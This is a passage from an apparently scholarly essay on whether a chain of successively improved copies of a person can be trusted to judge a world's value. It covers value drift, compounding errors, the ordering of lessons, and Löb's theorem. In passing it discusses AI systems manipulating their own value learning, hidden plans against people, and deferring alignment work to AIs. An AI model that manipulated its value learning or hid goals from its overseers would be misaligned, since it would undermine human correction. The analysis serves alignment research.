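He could run more chains. Suppose he runs three, each with a 5% rate of false passes, and builds a world only if all three approve. If their errors are unrelated, only about one bad world in 8,000 gets through, and approval means a 98% chance that the world is good. But all three chains start from the same teacher. Suppose 1% of bad worlds get through because every copy of her shares some flaw, such as a weakness for smiling faces. Then no number of chains can get the false-pass rate below 1%, and even if they never reject a good world, their joint approval means only about a 50% chance that the world is good.

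Measuring the rate would be hard too. If a test makes no errors in $n$ trials, a statistical rule of thumb is that its true error rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the operator would need about 3,000 worlds that he already knew to be bad, and the chain would have to reject every one. The bad worlds he can recognize without a chain are mostly ones the teacher could have vetoed herself, like the planet full of screaming. Rejecting 3,000 of those would be little evidence of how the chain handles mergers.

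Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a related distinction about what to train AI systems for. A statement's accuracy can be checked against reality, and a plan's competence against its outcomes, but coherent extrapolated volition, they point out, still defines correctness as what humanity would want. Similarly, an operator can check whether C5 forecasts better than C4 and understands more physiology. He has no comparable way to check whether she judges the worth of a merger better, so he has to infer that from the skills he can measure.

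### The same facts, presented differently

Whichever answer is right, someone has to give the copy the facts. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, examines the philosopher Richard Brandt's careful attempt to explain how a person could be fully informed. Brandt defines a good thing as one that is rational to desire, meaning that a person would desire it after what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. In this process, she repeatedly and vividly represents to herself all the information that could have a specific effect on her desires, drawing on the accepted science of her day, publicly accessible evidence and logic.

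But the same fact can be vividly represented in many ways. Someone could tell Cn that four thousand minds went into the last great merger and none came out, or that everything those minds remembered and loved is still there, in a mind that remembers having been each of them. Both statements might be true. Someone could also show her a film, a table of figures, or an hour of the merged mind's experience. If she condemns the planet after one presentation and praises it after another, there is no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts.

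A neutral presentation of the facts is hard to define. Facts are made vivid so that they can move the improved copy, and it is hard to say how much a neutral presentation of a death should move anyone. Showing her every version is better, but someone still has to decide which comes last and how many hours each one gets.

This is an awkward problem for the ideal-advisor answer, because the idealized reaction is supposed to determine what is good, and two equally informed reactions would give different results. An advocate of that answer could use the teacher's own standards to choose among presentations, if she has any that are definite enough. On the detector answer, presentation is an ordinary source of error. The operator can vary it and discard verdicts that change, though a verdict that stays the same could still be wrong.

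### Can one mind compare many lives?

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel argues that the approach is unworkable. According to crazy88 and the co-author, two of his objections depend on the claims that a person can evaluate some lives only by experiencing them, and that experiencing one life can leave her unable to experience another without bias. Mergers make both claims plausible. Someone who has never merged may not know what merging is like, and someone who has may be unable to experience separate life as anything but loneliness.

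Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible way around this. The idealized person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. He doubts it would work. When the memories return, she has a single outlook, shaped by everything she has been through, and remembering a life from that outlook may be very different from living it. The process might also drive her insane. Requiring a sane advisor may not help, because anyone similar enough to the original to speak for her might go insane too.

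His other objections don't depend on amnesia. A person's idealized self at thirty and her idealized self at sixty may give conflicting advice, and choosing between them seems arbitrary. An idealized self who has known a far richer existence may also see her ordinary counterpart as we would see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that her counterpart would be better off dead. That advice might reflect only the contrast between the two lives, even if the ordinary life is worth living.

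Rosati argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, explains the argument by comparing a choice of ice cream with a choice of lives. Someone choosing between licorice and peach keeps the same tastes whichever she eats. But someone choosing between a life of caring about other people's feelings and a life of stubbornly failing to notice them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop, and normally only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left with which to prefer one.

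Sobel also thinks that we need some of the limits an idealization removes in order to value things at all. He says they "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do (quoted in Murphy 1999). The teacher may treasure an old friendship partly because she has time for only a few. A copy of her with unlimited time and a perfect memory would know more about friendship than she does, but might not see why anybody would give up a good job to stay near a friend.

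In reply, crazy88 and the co-author propose dividing the work among several minds. They describe a parliament, a model taken from Bostrom, in which an AI simulates versions of a person extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths. Some of these versions then vote and trade with each other. Voting combines their conflicting views, and no version needs amnesia because none lives every life. They admit that it is less clear how a parliament deals with the advisor who thinks her ordinary self would be better off dead. They also point out that members may misjudge lives they haven't lived. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, a randomly chosen parliament could have a mad majority.

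They think such defects might be fatal to a definition of value but tolerable in a method for discovering it. An ideal-advisor theory has to give a plausible answer in every case because it is meant to define a person's good. Coherent extrapolated volition only has to inform an AI well enough that the future turns out to be a nice place to live. Similarly, the test doesn't require Cn to rank every possible life, as long as she can tell a planet worth having from one that isn't. A panel might manage that with one copy who has merged and come back and another who has only studied mergers from outside, provided they end up agreeing.

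Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that imagining such an advisor leads to vexing problems. He suggests a weaker standard, on which full information means everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This gets rid of the chameleon, but the operator started a chain because the teacher may not be capable of understanding the merging planet. If he limits the last copy to the teacher's capacities, he may learn nothing that the teacher couldn't have told him.

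### Does the improved self still speak for the original?

A person might have no reason to care what even a coherent advisor wants for her. Rosati holds that a person's good has to connect with what that person cares about. Her example, as Norlin summarizes it, is someone who freely points out her friends' faults. The advisor needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them, and an empathetic advisor will want the person to stop. But if the person has no empathy, she may not care what this imaginary advisor wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of herself is obsessed with it.

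In Shemmer's example, my informed self converts to a religion, which the information permits but doesn't require. From his point of view it would be good for me to follow, but from mine it would be unreasonable, even after I hear what he wants. The teacher could say the same if C6 came to revere great mergers and nothing C6 had learned obliged her to.

Rosati does not require the informed self to be the same person in the ordinary sense. According to Shemmer, she holds that the informed self's reactions can have authority if they address the concerns that made the person look for a better vantage point. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers part of Rosati's case by counting a person's ideals among their motivations. The tactless woman may have no empathy and still wish she were kinder, in which case she has a reason to listen to her informed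 self.

Sarch (2010) examines Rosati's five arguments for the premise that something can add to a person's well-being only if she is capable of caring about it, and concludes that none succeeds. If he is right, the teacher's indifference to Cn's advice doesn't show that the advice is bad. But this is a strange way to defend an ideal-advisor account, since one reason for wanting such an account was that it links a person's good to what moves her.

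Shemmer is more worried about the advisor's goodwill. If the informed self wanted a life of leisure for herself and hard work for the original, we would conclude that she perversely wants the original to suffer, not that hard work is good for the original. Advice is worth having only from an advisor who applies the right standards. We could require her to be benevolent, but being benevolent towards someone means aiming at that person's well-being, which the account was supposed to define.

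To avoid this circle, Shemmer proposes that the advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to somebody the original has good reason to trust, even if the original can't follow the justification herself. A chain of endorsements could supply such a person. The teacher can't follow C9's reasons for approving the planet, but C8 may be able to, and the teacher has some reason to trust C8 if trust carries over from one link to the next. Shemmer thinks an account of well-being with this requirement is coherent but still conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people, because it excludes goods that the informed self came to want through changes she can't justify to others.

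None of this matters much if the improved copy's role is to detect whether a world is good. A patient doesn't need her radiologist to share her outlook on life, and a copy with alien tastes is fine if its judgments are accurate. But those tastes make it harder for the teacher to tell whether they are accurate.

### Carlsmith's argument about authority

Carlsmith accepts that people can be wrong about how to get what they want. For example, a man who devotes himself to making his puppy happy is making a mistake if the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. But Carlsmith doubts that any idealized self determines what a person should want.

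He compares people with an imaginary machine whose goal, making paperclips, is written down in one place in its code. Engineers could make the machine as clever as they liked and check that the goal hadn't changed. They could read the goal directly, without asking what an idealized version of the machine would want. People, by contrast, have a tangle of desires, habits and second thoughts, which idealization is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. On this view, the teacher's values are whatever the idealization procedure produces, so nobody can require it to preserve them. Nor can anyone choose the procedure for its accuracy, because there is no independent truth for it to match.

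Something else has to determine which procedure is right, and Carlsmith considers three candidates. Full information is a candidate because it includes every fact about the world, but the teacher could have it and still not know how to trade off two things she wants for their own sake. If the designer adds empathy, a calm mood, or voting rules for a committee of copies, he is making his own value judgements.

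It is unclear whether the teacher's actual preferences about how to reflect should decide the matter. She may be torn about those too, and it isn't obvious why her wishes about her desires should outrank the desires themselves. Her preferences about how to reflect can also be mistaken. If she learned that her favourite method would make her give up something she treasures, she might sensibly see that as a reason against the method.

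Justifying an idealization procedure by the preferences a person would have after it is circular, because the procedure shapes those preferences. A person can come out of brainwashing convinced that it helped her see the truth. Carlsmith concludes that it is too easy for a procedure to win the approval of the person it produces.

A chain of endorsements starts with the actual teacher and needs approval before each step, which makes it look like a sensible compromise. But if the result is meant to constitute what is valuable, any stopping point looks arbitrary, since a more thorough process might have caught a mistake. Carlsmith considers a very similar process, in which ten copies of a person think for a thousand years and never take a step of reasoning that another ten copies wouldn't endorse after thinking about it for a thousand years. He asks why there should be ten copies and not a hundred,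 or why another layer of copies doesn't check the checkers.

Carlsmith ends up treating idealized selves as candidate advisors, whom a person can follow or not. When a friend was distressed that his own idealized self might turn out to be a villain, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject both the villain and the procedure that produced him. Likewise, the teacher could hear everything Cn has to say in favour of the planet and still refuse. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of what keeps such a choice from being arbitrary. This is a gap in his position, because if the teacher's choice doesn't have to conform to anything, it is hard to explain what she would get wrong by choosing hastily.

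The best defence of deferring to an improved copy comes from Christiano's reply to Carlsmith. Christiano agrees that idealization doesn't really work as a definition of value, but thinks it is useful when people are badly placed to work out what is good, for example because they are busy fending off a catastrophe or competing with one another. They may be able to describe a version of themselves without those problems whom they would trust more, including on how to improve further. To avoid accepting just any procedure that approves of itself, he suggests small steps, each of which ratifies the next. Carlsmith finds this reasonable.

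The defence works because it needs only a comparison. A teacher who has slept, has read the reports and has a year to discuss them with sensible colleagues will probably judge the planet better than the same teacher at midnight with a decision due by morning. She can see this without a theory of the ideal judge, just as a patient can seek a second opinion without first ruling out a third. Christiano also says that the defence weakens once a few steps have fixed the most obvious problems, because the copies then face hard questions about which further changes are improvements. Even the early steps involve value judgements, because they can shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

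The test can still be useful when idealized selves disagree about some things. Carlsmith grants that his possible selves might value very different things, but he still thinks it would be a mistake to spend his life torturing cats, because none of the remotely plausible ones would want that. So a person can reasonably defer to her improved selves where nearly all of them agree, and they are more likely to agree on what to reject than on what to recommend.

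A more ambitious argument for deferring is a wager. If careful reflection always leads to the same conclusions, someone who ignores it misses out, and if it leads to many different ones, she loses nothing by adopting one of them. This works for someone without firm views, but someone with settled convictions might give up what she cares about most for the result of a rather arbitrary procedure. The teacher can limit that risk by deferring selectively. She might keep her conviction that mass killing is wrong and ask Cn only whether a great merger counts as mass killing.

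### When approval tracks value

On the ideal-advisor answer, the last copy's approval tracks what is good by the original's idealized values under these conditions:

- Reasonable ways of improving the original and of presenting the facts lead to the same answer about this world, even if they disagree about others.
- Cn is close enough to the idealized self on whatever the answer depends on. She can be ignorant of opera, but not of what happens to a mind in a merger.
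- Cn judges on behalf of C0, with goodwill towards her, and doesn't just report her own tastes.
- The original has some reason, in her present concerns or ideals, to accept this idealized self as a standard. If Carlsmith is right, this is partly a decision that she has to make, and no fact about Cn can make it for her.
- If the verdict is about the world and not only about the original's own life, her idealized concern extends to everyone in it.

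On the detector answer, approval tracks goodness under a different set:

- There is a fact about whether the world is good that does not depend on what the chain concludes.
- The original starts out near enough to the truth about value that knowledge and better reasoning bring her closer to it.
- False passes are rare compared with good worlds. If 1% of candidates are good and 90% of those pass, fewer than about 0.9% of bad worlds can pass before an approved world is more likely to be good than bad.
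- The error rates hold for the worlds that people actually submit, including very strange ones and ones that somebody designed to win approval.
- Where several copies or chains have to agree, they don't all make the same mistakes.

Both answers also require that what Cn learns about the world is true.

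## Can every step be approved and the last copy still judge badly?

The last copy can judge badly even if every step is approved, because endorsement need not be transitive. "Taller than" is transitive because if Ann is taller than Beth and Beth is taller than Clara, then Ann is taller than Clara. But if each copy trusts the next one's judgement because the two are similar, the first may be too different from the last to trust it, since many small differences can add up to a large one.

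Suppose every copy's values had a position on a line, and each copy endorsed any successor within one unit of her own. The schoolteacher starts at 0. She endorses C1 at 1, C1 endorses C2 at 2, and after a hundred steps the chain reaches C100 at 100. Every endorsement was sincere and followed the rule. But the teacher would accept only copies between −1 and 1, so she would have rejected every copy from C2 onward.

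A hundred units is the worst case, in which every step goes the same way. If each copy moved one unit left or right at random, the chain would typically end about 10 units from the start, because the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. That is still ten times further than the teacher would accept. To end much further away, the chain needs a steady push in one direction. Two thought experiments show where such a push might come from.

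### Armstrong's seven stages

Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, objected to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition on the grounds that he had no reason to trust even his own extrapolated wishes. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, imagined himself going through seven versions:

1. Armstrong 1 is the man as he is. He wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more.
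2. Armstrong 2 wants to go further. He turns himself into a perfect altruist towards humans and increases his concern for animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more than animals, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
4. Armstrong 4 worries that sentience has no clear definition and seems arbitrary anyway. He extends his concern to all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that life has a blurred edge too, with viruses on it. He decides to value everything worthwhile, including art and beauty.
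6. Armstrong 6 asks what makes a thing worthwhile, given that the right beholder might find beauty in anything. He makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 sees animals eating one another and destroying valuable rocks. He decides that the most moral thing he can do is to try to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in stasis.

Armstrong claims only that something like this could happen. He thinks we might be able to rely on a person's ideal self to act well, but not to choose well whom to become next, especially after several rounds. This is a problem for the test because C1 both takes over as judge and decides who comes next. The teacher may be right that C1 would settle ordinary disputes more kindly than she does, but still be wrong to let C1 decide what C2 will care about.

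He also doesn't think Armstrong 7's values are any better for having developed from his own. He says he could probably come to accept any values under torture. An imaginary opponent objects that this path is different because he would have wanted to follow it. He answers that he has to change the path now that he knows where it ends, but he isn't sure whether to give up on altruism, on altering his own motives, or on learning more.

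Several readers found faults in the seven stages. One, moridinamael, pointed out that valuing "all worthwhile things" just means valuing all valuable things, and that a cleverer Armstrong 5 should have noticed the circularity. Another, bartimaeus, said that a blurred boundary doesn't make everything on either side of it equally sentient, so Armstrong 4 would look for a way to value creatures to different degrees. A third thought that destroying all life would waste genetic information that took billions of years to evolve. Armstrong told this reader to substitute a different value drift if that one wasn't convincing.

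The objections are good, and they suggest that copies who really did reason better would not take this particular route. Armstrong's reply is fair if he claims only that drift is possible, but it leaves open how likely drift is. One reason for caution is that, according to *Living on a Slippery Slope*, slippery-slope arguments easily sway people even when the details are vague or missing.

### Gandhi and the pills

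Armstrong's title alludes to a story about Gandhi, which *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* tells at length. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He refuses it, even for $1 million, because he is a pacifist and doesn't want the deaths it would cause. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1% less reluctant to kill. A man with 99% of Gandhi's reluctance is still very unlikely to hurt anybody, and the money could save lives, so Gandhi takes the pill, and then he gets the same offer again.

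If the original Gandhi thought ahead, he might decide to stop after five pills, because 95% is the lowest level of reluctance to kill at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95%, cares slightly less about pacifism, and thinks that 90% would be no disaster. If every Gandhi is comfortable with losing a further five points, twenty such decisions leave him with $100 million and no reluctance to kill.

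Unlike Armstrong's versions, who all think they are becoming better people, Gandhi knows that each pill makes him a little worse by his current standards. He takes it for the benefit that comes with it. An improvement step could involve the same kind of trade. A course on merging minds might leave the teacher much better informed but, after months of watching mergers, slightly less disturbed when a person disappears into one. She would probably accept that trade, and so might each of the next forty copies.

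The two stories also differ in why each person keeps taking the next step. Philosophers distinguish logical slippery slopes, where accepting the first step leaves you with no principled reason to refuse the next, from causal ones, where taking the first step makes you more likely to take the next whether or not you have a reason to. Gandhi is on a causal slope. Good arguments against the fiftieth pill exist, but they have less effect on a man with 51% of his reluctance left. Armstrong starts on a logical slope, and a better argument about sentience might have stopped him. But his versions also rewrite their own motives, which makes the slope causal as well. If only arguments had led Armstrong 3 to his view of animals, other arguments could change his mind back, but once he has altered what he cares about, his concern can outlast the bad argument that led to it.

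*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* suggests that Gandhi choose an arbitrary stopping point and bind himself to it. He could swear to take only five pills, or hand his most valuable possessions to a friend, who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. An outside enforcer is useful because 95%-Gandhi would like to set a new stopping point at 90%. The same problem can arise without a pill. The post also describes someone playing a computer game who means to go to bed at midnight, allows himself ten more minutes, and feels the same way at 12:10.

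### How errors add up

A chain can also go wrong through plain mistakes. If each step has a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that a hundred steps contain no fault is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Even if each step is 99% reliable, a chain of 100 steps will contain at least one fault about 63% of the time. For a 95% chance of no faults, each step would have to fail less than about once in 1,950 times.

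Yudkowsky (2008), in *What I Think, If Not Why*, described a similar danger for an AI that rewrites itself. By default, he expected, it would make haphazard changes that were improvements on the whole but might also shift its values. Eventually it would become clever enough to guarantee that further changes preserved its values, and it would then keep whatever values it had forever. He wanted methods whose guarantee would hold through a billion self-modifications. For even a 90% chance of making a billion changes without a fault, the failure rate per change would have to be below about one in 9.5 billion. Nobody could establish a rate that low by trial and error, and Yudkowsky did not think testing was enough.

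These figures treat every fault as permanent, but a later copy might notice an earlier copy's mistake and repair it. Let $d_t$ be the distance between copy $C_t$'s judgement and what it ought to be. Suppose each step adds one unit of new error and carries over a proportion $r$ of the old error. Then, starting from zero,

$$d_{t+1} = r\,d_t + 1, \qquad d_t = \frac{1-r^t}{1-r} \quad (r \neq 1)$$

When $r = 1$, the total after $t$ steps is simply $t$.

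| $r$ | What each copy does to old errors | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Removes a tenth of them | 6.5 | 10 | Settles at 10 |
| 0.99 | Removes a hundredth of them | 9.6 | 63 | Settles at 100 |
| 1 | Leaves them alone | 10 | 100 | Grows steadily |
| 1.05 | Makes them 5% worse | 12.6 | about 2,600 | Grows faster and faster |

Over a long chain, correcting old errors matters much more than taking careful steps. Halving the new error at each step halves every total in the table, while lowering $r$ from 1.05 to 0.9 reduces the hundred-step total from about 2,600 to 10. The operator would learn little from a short trial about which row applies to his chain, because the totals differ by at most a factor of two after ten steps and he can't directly measure a copy's distance from good judgement.

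Errors could grow because some of them damage the ability to catch others. A copy who has become a little too impressed with her own intelligence will check her work less carefully, and so will the successor she chooses. But errors can keep growing like this only if the copies also relax the one-unit rule or get worse at judging how far away their successors are. With $r = 1.05$, the hundredth step alone would be about 125 units long, and a predecessor who kept to the rule and judged the distance correctly would refuse it. Such copies could still drift steadily, but by at most 100 units over a hundred steps instead of 2,600.

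### What would make copies correct errors?

Some writers hope that AI systems which start out nearly right will correct themselves. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* sets out what this would take. A basin of attraction is a set of starting points that all lead to the same end, as rain falling anywhere in a valley reaches the same lake. An AI inside the basin would get closer and closer to what people want, which corresponds to an $r$ below 1. The post has three requirements:

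- The AI has to be willing to change its goals, and to stay willing for as long as they need improvement.
- It has to care about what people want, so that the changes aim at that.
- Repeated changes have to make progress overall, without taking the AI out of the basin on the way.

It is hard to make an AI willing to change its goals, because if it uses its present goals to decide whether to replace them, it will always decide not to. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a related conflict. An agent that is supposed to learn new values from people, but acts on its current ones in the meantime, has a motive to manipulate what it learns. He gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem. In a chain of copies, an indifferent copy, who didn't mind what her successor cared about, would not resist improvement, but she would also have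 no reason to undo a predecessor's mistake.

A copy therefore needs a standard other than her present values. In the basin argument, an AI's standard is the purpose its human makers had in building it, or should have had if they made a mistake. For a copy of the teacher, the natural standard is the teacher. C40 could look through C0's records, or talk to C0, and discover that she no longer cares about something C0 treasured, although no copy ever learned anything that counted against it. This would catch some drift, but it wouldn't tell her whether C0 was right about mergers, because the chain was started precisely because C0 had no reliable opinion about them.

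False beliefs are probably easier to correct than misplaced values. If C3 wrongly believes that merged minds feel no fear, C4 may find evidence that they do. But C3 may also have grown fond of mergers because of her mistake, and that fondness might outlast the belief. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that even a dictator's extrapolated wishes would probably lead to a decent world. Its author expects that nearly everyone with an intact mind would, on reflection, give up false beliefs that matter for the future. A commenter replied with the case of a zealot who wants sinners to burn in hell. On learning that there is no God, the zealot might stop wanting this, or might by then want it for its own sake, as part of a just world. Neither the author nor the commenter had data, though the author wondered about running a survey. If the commenter is right, $r$ could be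 0.9 for C3's beliefs and 1 for the sympathies that grew out of them.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026) applies the same hope to AI systems that take over the work of making their successors safe. The first systems would not need to be perfect, because they would improve their own alignment and wisdom as they went. But according to the essay, they would need to be free of hidden plans against people and have good judgement in fields where feedback is poor or doesn't exist. The ethics of merging minds is such a field, so in the teacher's case this hope depends on an ability that the operator can hardly check.

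Copies could also correct one another. *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* describes a hypothetical population of varied simulated Yudkowskys, each likely to break in a slightly different way, who notice and fix each other's faults. The author doesn't know whether they could manage this. An operator could similarly produce ten candidates for C5 by different routes and have them examine each other before C4 chose one. They would have a fair chance of spotting a fault that only one of them had, but the method would help little with a fault they all shared. Armstrong, for example, would have gained little from being examined by nine others who also wanted to be more altruistic.

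### Keeping the original in charge

If later copies can't be relied on to correct drift, the original could stay around to prevent it. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, moridinamael thought Yudkowsky's proposal already implied something like this. Armstrong 2 would plead his case to Armstrong 1, who would never be deleted, and there would be no Armstrong 3 until Armstrong 1 had signed off. In the one-unit model, if C0 has to sign off on every copy, no copy gets more than one unit away from her, however long the chain is.

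Another commenter, nigerweiss, proposed that the AI treat a change to a person's values like any other action. It would predict everything that would follow, including later changes, and not make even the first change if the person would find the result objectionable. This would stop Armstrong at stage 1. But nigerweiss also saw a drawback. A profoundly racist person would never accept a version of his values without the racism, even if more data and fewer biases had removed it.

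Armstrong's post made Lukas_Gloor think of a white man in the 18th century who opposes rights for black people because rights for women would come next, and who dislikes that prospect because he has false beliefs about women. Gloor concluded that Armstrong 1 should get no vote on the final result until he has gone through all the arguments, since his own values may have consequences he hasn't noticed and would find even stranger. A third reader compared Armstrong to children who foresee that they will care more about work and less about play, and set out to solve "the problem of growing up".

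These are strong arguments against letting the original veto whatever shocks her, and they fit Yudkowsky's worry about Americans of 1800 inspecting the year 2000, but they don't show that the last copy deserves trust. Armstrong 7 could also claim that Armstrong 1 recoils only because he hasn't followed the reasoning. He would see the destruction of life as progress, just as we see the abolition of slavery. Somebody has to examine the steps to tell the cases apart. The 18th-century man would change his mind by losing false beliefs about people, whereas Armstrong 5 and 6 discover nothing new about viruses or rocks. Gloor agreed that Armstrong's chain must have gone wrong, based on the reasoning at each stage rather than the conclusion. So the teacher's horror at C100 is a good reason to recheck the steps, but it doesn't justify rejecting the verdict without that check.

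Carinthium proposed checking the copies by simulating a debate between the first version and the seventh. If the seventh persuades the first, the seventh's values stand. If not, the extrapolation stops at the last version who can persuade the first, such as the fourth. This is fairer than a veto, since the 18th-century man would at least hear the evidence about women before he decided.

Viliam_Bur asked whether hypnosis would count as being persuaded. People at stage 7 might even see hypnosis as the considerate way to talk to simpler minds, because it saves time. Carinthium then ruled out any method that the other side would see as brainwashing if it had all the facts. Khafra said that choosing the morally relevant facts is a large part of the original problem. Khafra suggested a text channel that carries only if-then statements with probabilities attached, but wasn't sure that it would prevent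 brainwashing, or that many racists would change their minds over it. Limits that protect the early copy from manipulation may also block experiences she would have learned from. And the more advanced the late copy is, the less we learn from her winning the argument, because she could perhaps win it from either side.

Capping the number of steps avoids the need for anyone to win an argument. Nigerweiss suggested a maximum of two or three, which would allow some growth without letting values drift anywhere horrifying. The resulting version of the person could then raise or lower the limit. But that could defeat the cap, because if C3 raises it to six, C6 can raise it to nine, just as 95%-Gandhi moves his fence to 90%. To work, the cap has to stay where C0 put it. It also has to limit the size of each step, or the operator could combine a hundred small changes into one large one. But a chain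 of three modest steps may well end before anyone in it understands the merging planet.

The operator might do better to restrict the kinds of step the copies can take. Armstrong and Gandhi both get into trouble by altering their motives directly. The copies could be free to study, rest and think for as long as they liked, but need C0's consent for any direct change of motive. Then the 18th-century man could lose his false beliefs, but Armstrong 2 could not turn himself into a perfect altruist unless Armstrong 1 agreed. This would protect C0's motives only partly, because study changes motives too, as the teacher's course on mergers did. It would also prevent some progress, since a racist whose contempt didn't depend on any false belief would keep it. Carinthium was willing to accept that some racists might have no improved self without the racism.

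### The first forbidden step

Yudkowsky answered Armstrong's post with a short scene in which he shows a young AI the seven stages as an example of what extrapolation should not do. The AI accepts the example and asks him which transition is the first forbidden one and what general rule forbids it.

Readers could not agree on which step went wrong. Manfred chose the first, because "more altruism" is the sort of thing people feel they should say and is too vague to preserve what they value. If Armstrong had asked for more altruism by some specific, well-understood mechanism, someone might at least have noticed the flaws. Leplen objected to Armstrong 3's attempt to care about all sentient creatures equally. Lukstafi chose the last step, since the earlier ones had reasons behind them. With the earlier complaints about Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5, that makes five places where the chain might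 have gone wrong, though all these readers could see that it had.

In the one-unit model, no single step stands out as the one to forbid, because every step is the same size and the harm lies in the total. An operator could forbid copies more than ten units from C0, but the eleventh step, the first one forbidden, is no worse in itself than the tenth. The operator would have to defend the limit as Gandhi defends his fence, as an arbitrary line that is better than no line.

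A commenter called cousin_it continued the scene. The man admits that he isn't smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI has no objection, but asks him for a general rule for deciding which upgrades are safe, and he can't supply one. Choosing safe upgrades seems to require the wisdom that the upgrades were meant to provide.

This is less of a problem for familiar steps, such as a night's sleep or a year of study, which people already take without such a rule, as in the "bucket brigade" reply of Christiano and colleagues. But people have no experience of modifying themselves to be perfectly altruistic, or of thinking a thousand times faster. A chain will probably need some unfamiliar steps like these to reach a copy that can judge the merging of minds, and the man in the scene still has no rule for them.

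### The comparison with Löb's theorem

Cousin_it also remarked that coherent extrapolated volition had run into "Yudkowsky's Löb problem". Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic. Let $T$ be a formal system that can express arithmetic, such as the standard Peano axioms, and let $\Box P$ stand for the statement that $T$ proves $P$. The theorem is that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

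In words, if $T$ proves "if $P$ is provable in $T$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ already proves $P$. Suppose $T$ proved this if-then statement for every $P$, so that it could certify all its own proofs. It would then prove the statement for "0 = 1", and by the theorem it would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true.

A machine that acts only when it can prove an action safe has trouble building a successor. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, so it looks for a general proof that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. It can't find one if the successor uses the same formal system. It may be able to find one for a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. A designer could start with a system strong enough for a hundred handovers, but not for an unlimited number.

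This problem partly resembles the chain of copies. In both cases a judge has to approve, in advance, a mind whose later reasoning she can't check item by item, and would like a general rule that makes checking unnecessary. Otherwise the two problems are almost opposites, because the machine rejects a successor that reasons exactly as it does and shares all its goals, while Armstrong's versions approve successors with different goals every time. Löb's theorem is also about proof, so it doesn't stop a teacher who is 99% confident in C1 from endorsing it. Her problem is instead that small chances of error accumulate along the chain. Armstrong said he had the idea well before he heard of the theorem, and nobody in the discussion worked out the comparison in detail.

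The theorem would apply more directly if an operator tried to prevent drift by requiring a formal proof, at every link, that the next copy's reasoning was sound. This might eliminate drift, but the chain could run out of successors that anyone could approve and end without a verdict.

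## Would the verdict depend on the person and the path?

Even if no copy ever drifted further from the teacher than the teacher would accept, the chain's verdict could still be arbitrary. Somebody has to decide what the copies study and in what order, and a different decision might have led the same teacher to the opposite verdict.

### The same facts in two orders

The operator has two accurate lessons about the merging planet. One is a month of interviews with minds that came out of great mergers, who remember all their earlier lives and continue the old projects. The other is a collection of letters that minds wrote the night before a merger, many of them to say goodbye to friends.

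In one chain, the interviews come first and convince C1 that a person survives wherever her memories and projects do. C2 then reads the letters, which remind her of what emigrants write before they sail, and she approves of the planet. In another chain, the same teacher starts with the letters, and C1 comes to think that a person is a single point of view, which a merger ends. When C2 gets to the interviews, she hears strangers sincerely reciting the memories of the dead, and she condemns the planet.

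Every copy in both chains had good reason to endorse her successor, because the successor had studied accurate material, did better on questions with checkable answers, and had changed her mind only modestly. The two final copies know exactly the same facts.

If the lessons were only evidence about a question with a fixed meaning, their order shouldn't matter. Under Bayes' rule, a lesson that quadruples the odds and one that cuts them to a quarter cancel out in either order. Order matters here because the first lesson changes how the copy reads the next one. Suppose the interviews push her towards approval and the letters push her away from it, and each moves her opinion by 2 points if it comes first but by only 1 point if it comes second. Then the chain that starts with the interviews ends at 2 − 1 = +1, and the chain that starts with the letters ends at −2 + 1 = −1.

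An operator who runs only one of these chains gets a pass or a fail, with no sign that the other order would have reversed it. If he runs both, he gets one approval and one rejection, and the basic test has no rule for combining them. On the detector answer, one of the chains must be wrong, but he can't tell which from the endorsements. On the ideal-advisor answer, the teacher's idealized values may not settle the question, in which case neither verdict is false by her values.

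The two final copies could meet. A sensible copy who learns that a different timetable would have reversed her opinion should become less sure of it. The copies might then agree, or both might end up without a verdict.

Real courses would be much harder to check. Ten lessons can come in 3,628,800 different orders, and somebody also has to choose the ten. A commenter called seed raised the problem of selection under Armstrong's post about his seven stages. No brain can hold everything there is to know, so an AI that extrapolates a person has to select what that person learns. Seed thought a person might come to care more about others after a hundred heartwarming stories, but less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

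### Attractors

Chains that separate early needn't keep moving apart. Each might settle into an attractor, a set of values reached from any starting point within its basin of attraction. A small accident can determine where a teacher ends up if her values start near the boundary between two basins, but the order of her lessons hardly matters if they start well inside one.

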